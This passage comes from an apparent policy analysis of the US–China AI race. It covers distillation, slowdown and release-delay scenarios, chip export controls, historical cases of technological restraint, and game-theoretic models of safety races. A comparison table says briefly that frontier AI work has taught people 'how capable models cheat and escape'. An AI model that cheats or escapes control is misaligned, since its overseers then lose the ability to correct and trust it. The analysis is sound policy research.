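
The best-known form is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that companies also use it legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

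Anthropic says five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a new design. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found that distillation from American models had become common in Chinese industry, often for small, cheap models. The technique can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers who use it still need advanced chips.

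The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts Chinese laboratories' lag from 13 months to about 6.5. The formula counts that as two doublings, so 80,000 Hours compares it to giving the laboratories four times as many chips. The estimate relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. Saif Khan also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written for the Institute, so his view is hardly independent confirmation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks people exaggerate how much distillation explains.

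Followers can also save money by waiting. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers sell more widely and cheaply months later. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length, several laboratories soon followed with their own. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

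### What a six-month slowdown would do

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that we should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. This depends on how much Chinese laboratories would slow down as well.

Suppose American laboratories continue research at full speed but hold each new model back for an extra six months. A fully dependent follower would reach every later capability six months later. A half-dependent one would be delayed by three months, and an independent one would not be delayed at all. The table compares the release delay with a cut in research that delays American progress itself by six months. The starting gap is seven months between public models, or nine months counting unreleased American ones.

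| Chinese dependence | Public gap after either policy | Full gap after a release delay | Full gap after a research cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 months | 15 months | 9 months |
| Half | 4 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months | 3 months |

American models would reach customers six months late under either policy, so customers would see the same gap. But after a release delay, American laboratories would still have the stronger models internally. If China depends at all on American releases, the delay would increase the full American lead, counting those internal models.

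ChinaTalk suggests that a six-month hold might leave the balance between the best American and Chinese models much as it is, because Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new American models to learn from. That would mean Chinese progress depends almost entirely on American models. The Institute for Progress's estimate fits better if Chinese progress depends about half on them. If learning from public American models always closes half the gap between those models and what China could do alone, a six-month delay sets Chinese laboratories back three months.

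For a cut in research, the public gap that remains is

starting gap − months of progress lost × (1 − dependence)

Companies that worked at half speed for a year would lose six months of progress. Amodei wants to gain a year or two. If China is half dependent on American progress, losing a year of progress would leave the United States one month ahead in public models, or three months counting unreleased ones. Chinese models would match the public American ones if the United States lost 14 months of progress, or only seven if China is independent. So Amodei's lower figure may fit within the lead, but the higher one doesn't unless China slows down for some other reason.

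Stopping distillation would help less than these figures might suggest. By the Institute's estimate, China would be 13 months behind without any drafting, instead of 6.5. If American laboratories then lost six months of progress, the gap would be 7 months instead of 3.5. But a follower that doesn't draft keeps its pace when the leader slows down. Blocking drafting would therefore double the lead only until the Americans had lost 13 months of progress, when the gap would close with or without drafting.

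Blocking copiers completely also looks unlikely. Anthropic says its latest measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects them to find workarounds. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some also sell users' conversations as training data.

A release delay has a commercial cost too. If the public gap falls from seven months to four, more customers may choose a cheaper Chinese model. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and ChinaTalk doubts that all the revenue American companies lost would go to China.

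These calculations also assume that progress would be uninterrupted without a slowdown. Parrack points out that failed training runs, emergency pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, slowing down would cause less delay than the table implies.

### When AI does the research

The calculation treats every month of lead as equally valuable. That would be wrong if AI became able to improve itself quickly, because whoever built such AI first might extend their lead before anyone else could catch up. Opponents of a slowdown could then accept all the figures above and still say that giving up three months of lead is too dangerous.

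Parrack answers that automated research would also need compute. A laboratory can use more chips to run more automated researchers and experiments, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a 3.5 to 1 advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally capable models. If an American laboratory fell three months behind and kept that advantage, it could catch up in a little over three months.

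But a laboratory that is behind has less capable models. If a Chinese laboratory's better AI doubled the speed of its research, the gain would outweigh the American advantage in chips, and the Americans would keep falling behind. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think fully automated research may be coming, but are much less sure how much it would speed up progress.

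One proposal is to decide beforehand which levels of automation would be too dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The United States would therefore slow down only once there was evidence of danger, but that might be just when a small lead mattered most.

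Chinese laboratories also appear to be closest to American ones in coding, which makes up most of the work of AI research. According to ChinaTalk, coding is also where they have gained most by following American laboratories. American companies can hide a model's reasoning, but a customer who uses the model to write software can still see the code and many of the steps the model takes, and can run the code to check it. A Chinese laboratory can train on all of this. The average lag of seven months may therefore overstate the American lead in coding, the skill that would matter most.

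### Theft and efficiency

Theft could end the American lead much faster than a slowdown would. A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without repeating the training. Parrack argues that the lead is illusory as long as China could steal it overnight, and that leading laboratories are not on course to withstand attacks by a determined government. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

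But a release delay on its own makes theft more tempting, because the companies would hold models further ahead of anything a rival could buy. In the fully dependent case, a thief who copied the best American model would gain 15 months instead of nine.

Chinese laboratories might also catch up by using their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek became famous for this in 2025, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely followed ranking of coding models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that there is no particular reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find such improvements faster than those with many, which can test more ideas. Improvements also spread, and a method that helps both sides equally doesn't close the gap.

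This is a good reply to the claim that scarcity gives China an advantage, but some methods may help a laboratory with few chips more than one with many. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models, so American companies can often learn from them. If American laboratories slowed down, they would also publish or leak fewer ideas for China to use. No estimate of the lead can rule out the most worrying case, in which Chinese researchers discover a way to make chips much less important and keep it secret.

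### Controls on chips

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. American chipmakers now need a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

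80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in what the two countries can use is much smaller because China buys, rents and smuggles so many American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The Institute for Progress puts the rented share at nearly a quarter of the total and attributes another fifth to smuggling, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

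ChinaTalk estimates in its headline that the rule is worth six months of lead. The earlier formula gives only about two months for losing a third of the compute. Six months could still be right if rented chips matter more than their share of compute suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips and include newer designs. The figure also depends on the Commerce Department enforcing the rule, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain.

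Chinese companies are already reporting delays. A source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay the laboratory Zhipu's next flagship model from November to early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's work said the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. Tencent's president said the company's model training would slow. These companies have an interest in blaming American rules for late products, but the rules are a plausible cause.

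Some Chinese companies can reduce the effect of the chip controls. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance probably have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find data centres in other countries. In the longer run, the controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* warns that this shift could be hard to reverse.

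Huawei cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates, according to ServerNews, that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia ships. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, predicts that Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, when it says AI may begin to improve itself rapidly. The controls would therefore help an American slowdown most if it came soon.

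### A pause enforced through chip production

Some supporters of a worldwide pause would enforce it by limiting the production of advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, so a few governments could restrict the supply of chips without inspecting every laboratory. A chip factory is also much harder to hide than a training run.

But even if chip production halted, laboratories could keep training on the chips they already have and find better ways to use them. China alone has the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, according to ServerNews. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large data centres too.

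China would also be agreeing to remain at its present disadvantage. Its government might accept that if it feared advanced AI enough, or if the agreement limited how much compute American companies could use for research. Otherwise it would have good reason to refuse and keep building its own chip industry. Any agreement of this kind would need technology that lets governments check each other's compliance without trusting each other, which Fist and colleagues recommend developing.

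### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that the obstacle to slowing down is largely psychological, because however far ahead American models are, people can point to another area where China seems to be winning.

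China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of limited use in AI without advanced chips. Laboratories in both countries also start from much the same data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web and Chinese companies rarely share data with each other.

People also worry that China will attract the best researchers. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and offer less compute. Qian acknowledges that American immigration policy could change this, but not quickly enough to matter during a slowdown.

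Qian is persuasive about these examples, though a reasonable person could still worry about theft or a sudden breakthrough. The argument does expose a weakness in any plan to get further ahead before slowing down. If the government doesn't say in advance how large a lead is enough, it can always find a reason to wait. It could instead set a minimum lead, name the tests that measure it and commit to slowing down while the lead stays above that minimum. The minimum would be partly arbitrary, but people could then debate a specific number.

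The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries gain very little by dropping safety rules to win the race, because AI capabilities spread within months and any lead soon disappears, while the dangers remain. He also thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. ChinaTalk and Parrack argue almost the reverse about the lead, that it would survive a slowdown. On either view, the United States would lose little by adopting safety rules. Neither argument works if a brief lead could become permanent.

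Many safety rules would slow AI development very little. Astral Codex Ten argued this in November 2025 about proposals that companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Johnson's objection to a moratorium does not apply to such rules.

### What the two governments have agreed

In July 2026 American officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and complained about distillation. The regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official cited by The Straits Times.

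After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement after the talks.

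Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that China is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Anthropic also wants democracies to secure a commanding lead, which would benefit its business. A lead might give American negotiators more to offer, since the United States could slow down in exchange for inspections. But Chinese commentators describe the measures that widen the lead as containment, and a government that expects its rival to keep tightening them has less reason to believe an offer to slow down. Nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast their companies can develop AI.

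## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the eight technologies by what was restricted, what rivals did, what people learned and whether the lessons became safeguards.

| Technology | What was restricted | What rivals did | What people learned | Safeguards that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Nothing, because Truman rejected restraint | The Soviet Union was already at work and caught up in three years | How to build it and, by accident, how far fallout spreads | A ban on tests in the atmosphere, nine years after the accident |
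| Biological weapons | American work on weapons, but not on defences | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | That the weapons worked, before the United States stopped | A treaty without inspections, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Recombinant DNA | Two kinds of experiment, then work without containment | Several countries adopted similar rules | That ordinary laboratory work was safer than feared | Containment rules, which evidence mostly loosened |
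| Cryptography | Publication and exports | Outsiders rediscovered secret methods and sold their own products | How to attack and strengthen ciphers | Stronger ciphers, which organisations install slowly |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money for research on new cell lines | Foreign scientists continued | How to make similar cells without embryos | A substitute that many scientists now use |
| Solar geoengineering | Some outdoor experiments and, in a few places, any use | A start-up moved and university research grew | Likely regional effects, mostly from models | Limits on some experiments, but none tested at scale |
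| Mirror life | Making the organism, by voluntary agreement and an American funding ban | Nobody is known to be trying | Why it could be dangerous, from ordinary biology | The restraint itself |
| Frontier AI | Very little within the United States | Chinese laboratories follow about seven months behind | How capable models cheat and escape | Voluntary promises and a few laws |

Biological weapons are the only case here in which a rival clearly took the lead after another country held back. The best-measured delays come from cryptography, where outsiders took 3 to 16 years to rediscover secret results. Estimates of delay in the other cases depend much more on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

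### When a restriction delays a technology

Five conditions make a worldwide delay more likely, and they overlap with the five that Matthan proposed for mirror life. Eight cases are too few to test each condition separately, and most conditions have an exception.

The recombinant DNA pause held partly because only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments. But even when few can do the work, one determined rival can be enough to limit the delay. Only two countries were close to a hydrogen bomb in 1950, and York estimated that American restraint would have gained about three years.

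If Chinese laboratories rely on American models, an American slowdown in AI would slow them too. But the effect depends on when the leader stops. Soviet biologists had copied much of the American weapons programme before Nixon closed it, and they could keep using what they had copied.

A restriction can also make other countries less dependent on the leading one. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to keep dangerous technologies from other countries. It finds that after the Cold War, such controls slowed determined governments but rarely stopped them, and encouraged them to develop the technology themselves. Cooperative arrangements were formally weaker but lasted longer.

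A government would gain little from mirror bacteria, which probably explains why there is no race to create them. Restraint in solar geoengineering is harder to explain by weak incentives, because a cheap way to cool the planet could be worth a great deal. Harvard still gave up its outdoor experiment under public pressure.

In some cases, other countries could observe the restraint. When the nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, each could tell whether the others had resumed. But rivals can also treat visible restraint as an opportunity, as some scientists in China, India and Brazil did when the United States limited stem-cell funding.

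Several industrial countries adopted similar rules for recombinant DNA research at about the same time, so scientists had little reason to move. Common rules are much less effective if a government can break them secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

Restrictions may also affect research more than the use of a finished technology. Sandberg gives the example of recreational drugs. Decades of prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on them, while production and use remained widespread. Scientists usually work openly and need funding and a good reputation, whereas drug dealers are already breaking the law.

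### When the work moves instead

Displacement is most likely when rivals are independent and have strong motives. Stalin's government would probably have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever Truman decided. China also has strong motives to develop AI, but its laboratories are less independent, which makes displacement less certain.

*Mobile people and money* make it easier for research to move abroad. Make Sunsets moved its balloon launches to the United States after Mexico announced a ban. But mobile funding can also keep research at home, as donations and state grants did for stem cell research.

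Research that needs only cheap equipment is easier to move abroad. A programmer could write encryption software in Brisbane as easily as in California, so American export controls moved some of that work abroad. Recombinant DNA experiments were also fairly cheap, but most of the American work stayed in the country.

In these cases, examples of work moving to another country are much easier to find than examples of leadership moving. A start-up with a few balloons can cross a border in days, but a leading research community also needs experienced people, suppliers and steady funding. One company's relocation is therefore weak evidence that a country is losing its lead.

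### When going first produces safeguards

The first-mover argument holds only if small or early versions of a technology provide valid evidence about later ones. Biologists could test a weakened bacterium because most laboratories used a similar one. AI only partly meets this condition, because studying today's models may not show how later ones will fail.

*Harm must also stay reversible while people learn.* Containment gave biologists a reasonable chance of stopping an accident with recombinant DNA, while a mirror bacterium might spread beyond anyone's control. Research can also have irreversible consequences without an accident, as when Soviet scientists took knowledge from the American weapons programme.

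Finally, *others must adopt the safeguards along with the technology*. This is easiest when the safeguard is part of the product. Banks that used the DES cipher automatically received its hidden protection against differential cryptanalysis. An AI model's abilities are easier to separate from the precautions around it. For example, a laboratory can train on an American model's answers without copying the American company's monitoring.

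Recombinant DNA comes closest to meeting all three conditions. That makes it a poor guide to technologies whose full-scale effects differ from those of early tests, or whose first accident could be too destructive to recover from.

### Safety, speed and what rivals know

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of two states racing for a dangerous technology. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and any increase in safety lowers its performance in the race by the same amount. Only the winner uses the technology, and the winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A disaster leaves both states with nothing.

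The better performer does not always win. Its chance is

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × performance lead))

Here *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead matters. Suppose two equally capable states are both fully safe, and one then cuts its safety to 0.8. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% if *m* is 1, and to 88% if *m* is 10.

If winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.1, the state lowers its expected payoff from 0.55 to 0.48 by cutting safety in the less decisive race, but raises it to 0.72 in the more decisive one. Its rival has the same incentive, so both may take risks that neither would take alone.

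The risk also depends on what the two states know about each other. If they learn that they are far apart, they have less reason to cut safety, but if they learn that they are close, each may cut it sharply to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness therefore raises the risk in very decisive races and lowers it in less decisive ones. In their main simulation, the effect reverses when *m* is about 6.

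The Space Race illustrates the danger of a close, public contest. The United States had given its satellite programme a fairly low priority, but sped it up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The race for long-range missiles shows that secrecy can be dangerous too. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet production, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the model, so the examples do not test it.

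A race can be more dangerous when one side is somewhat behind than when the two are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which each side can wait until it understands the technology better. They find that between bitter rivals, a capable state that is somewhat behind may gamble on an unsafe version, and the risk falls if it catches up. They also find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk, because a state becomes willing to use a version it would otherwise have avoided. A leader that shares a partial safeguard could therefore encourage a follower to take more risks.

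There is some experimental evidence that people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The more often a player chose unsafe development, the more likely they were to suffer a setback after winning or tying.

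The experiment's planned predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later analyses, players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. A setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

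### When both sides would rather pause

Competition does not always make racing the best choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can race, slow down or stop at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has gone beyond what that research can make safe, and a disaster would end both companies' profits.

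Both companies race when the danger is low, and self-interest makes them pace themselves when it is high enough. In between, either outcome is stable, so they might race or pace themselves depending on what each expects of the other. Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. That is a reason to let outside evaluators see unreleased AI models.

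Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about whether the technology is possible. By their formulas, a state whose rival paused would also pause if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely was good. If its rival raced, it would pause only if it thought losing control was nearly nine times as bad.

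Between those figures, both states would rather pause together than race, but neither wants to pause alone, so diplomacy and inspections could determine whether they pause. If one state is well ahead, it may pause by itself, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The result depends heavily on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, a belief the model does not explain. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

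*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state that slows AI alone risks falling behind, so almost any sustained restraint requires international verification. That is plausible for a technology with large military and commercial benefits, but it is not true of every technology, since the United States gave up biological weapons without such verification.

### When sharing technology can buy restraint

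A leader might also persuade a follower to leave the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the most powerful version of the technology. The follower gets useful knowledge without paying for the research or repeating the leader's accidents. The leader gets to finish first, and both face less danger because only one of them is experimenting.

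If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes. This threat makes sharing knowledge more reliable in some cases than paying the follower to stop. As a leader that pays gets further ahead, it has less to fear from the follower and less reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this and may refuse the money. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to the leader to restart the race.

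The deal may require a gap between leader and follower that is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's examples, a follower one step behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At two steps, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being overtaken. This happens when everyday uses of the technology are valuable enough that a distant follower would still do research. When they are worth less, a follower that is far enough behind may give up.

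Stafford and Trager find that a deal can sometimes work even if one side can't check whether the other is cheating. Their example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and received access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Military alliances also helped keep that number low, but some research suggests that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek the bomb.

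A similar bargain over AI would be difficult. Chinese laboratories already learn a great deal from American models without promising anything in return, so the United States has less to offer. China would also have to let the United States reach the most powerful AI first, which it is trying to avoid.

### Where the assumptions fail

Genentech used a synthetic gene, which was safer and faced fewer rules, and won the race to make insulin. That case does not fit the assumption in most of these models that safety slows a competitor down.

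The models also treat a state as one person with clear goals. The scientists and officials who expanded the Soviet biological weapons programme had their own interests, which a better estimate of the danger or of American strength might not have changed.

Another common assumption in the models is that the race has a single finish line. Stem-cell research and cryptography have none, since a scientist who comes second on one discovery can come first on the next. The hydrogen bomb had a clear first test, but a lead of a few months would have been worth little. In such cases, the models overestimate the reward for taking risks.

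They fit the danger of mirror life better, because a disaster would harm everyone. But nobody appears to be racing to create mirror life. Stem-cell research involved competition but no shared disaster to fear.

For AI, the weakest assumption may be that one state's capability does not depend on the other's, as in the main model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. That is wrong if Chinese laboratories advance partly by building on the leaders' work. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser contribute to the danger, the risk rises, because each side benefits less from its own caution.

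The models also differ on what a pause would achieve. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger comes from developing the technology further, so stopping removes any future risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a system that is already unsafe remains dangerous until safety research catches up. This fits AI better, because people can misuse or steal an existing AI system during a pause. The assumption in *Racing to Ruin* fits mirror life, as long as nobody has made it.

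Theorists have studied for years how competition can lead developers to spend too little on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this mechanism familiar and tries to estimate its size. Real races differ so much that the models are more useful for showing what a policy's success depends on than for predicting how well it will work.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

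Two wider surveys cover technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The first is by Matthijs Maas, who argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that restraint has been more common than most people think. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though many need further study.

States have abandoned radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network that resembled an early internet. They also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they began or considered. Their reasons included cost, bureaucratic rivalry, treaties and fear of an accident. In England, inventors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

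The second survey, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, uses a stricter definition. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms that would mainly affect others. This should exclude technologies that were simply bad investments.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* investigates three cases. It estimates that solar geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that some countries have lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by rejecting nuclear power. The third case is vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that not using them against Covid-19 led to the loss of $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

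These estimates suggest that people sometimes resist very strong incentives. But they are rough, and the figure for geoengineering depends on the technology working well. None of the three cases is mainly a military race, so they are weak evidence about what a government will do when it fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes on Maas's list are more relevant to that question.

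One objection is that many technologies on such lists didn't work or weren't worth the money, and a treaty that forbids something useless doesn't restrain anyone very much. Cost was one reason governments gave up nuclear-powered aircraft. Military weather control was unreliable when the United States tried it in Vietnam, and Sandberg notes that nobody has made it useful since.

Maas accepts that this explains some cases. But he argues that people too easily assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers stopped because of public pressure, treaty commitments or fear of the risks. Often no one can tell afterwards whether it would have worked, because the project ended too early. Motives can also be mixed, as Nixon's were when he gave up biological weapons.

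Even genuine restraint may only delay a technology. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important technological capability unless research effectively stops. A technology that has stayed unbuilt for 50 years does not disprove the conjecture, though 50 years could be long enough to develop a defence.

### How selection misleads both sides

A list of restrained technologies cannot show how often restraint succeeds unless someone also counts the failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of Maas's 160 candidates turn out to be real cases of restraint despite strong incentives. The same list would be consistent with a success rate of 50% if people tried and failed to restrain another 50 comparable technologies, or 10% if they failed with 450.

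Maas thinks that people underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because they are more likely to remember weapons that were built, such as nuclear weapons, than weapons that were not. Some decisions to abandon a technology may also remain secret.

Secrecy can hide failures too. Someone listing successful restrictions in 1985 could have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because the full scale of the Soviet programme was still unknown abroad. Some cases that look successful today may turn out to be failures when archives open or someone defects.

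The way researchers choose cases can decide a result in advance. Gallagher and colleagues charted five emerging technologies by whether export controls were feasible and whether they were desirable. None fell into the section where controls were neither. They explain that they had chosen technologies that policymakers already wanted to control or might still be able to control.

The eight technologies in the table are also a selected group, because people argued publicly about restricting all of them. This leaves out any technology that a company quietly dropped or that nobody thought to question. The past also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. A history of disasters that people survived can therefore make the worst risks look smaller than they are.

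People can also draw different lessons from the same event. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, but it failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers mostly treat the plan as a warning, though some also see it as evidence that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. Both readings are reasonable, so a government can't decide from this example alone whether to make a similar offer on AI.

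*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an online essay, uses past restrictions to argue that people could stop advanced AI. One reader objected that historical analogies can't account for unprecedented change. AI that sped up its own development would be such a change. Maas also warns that AI lacks several features that have helped restraint in the past. For example, it is profitable long before it reaches its most dangerous form, and no single institution controls it.

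Researchers could reduce the selection problem by starting with an old list of proposed technologies, such as a government forecast from 1960, and tracing what happened to every item. They would then count the technologies that people built, the ones that failed and the ones that people chose not to pursue. They would still have to judge which unbuilt technologies could have worked, but knowing the outcomes would not affect which cases they chose.
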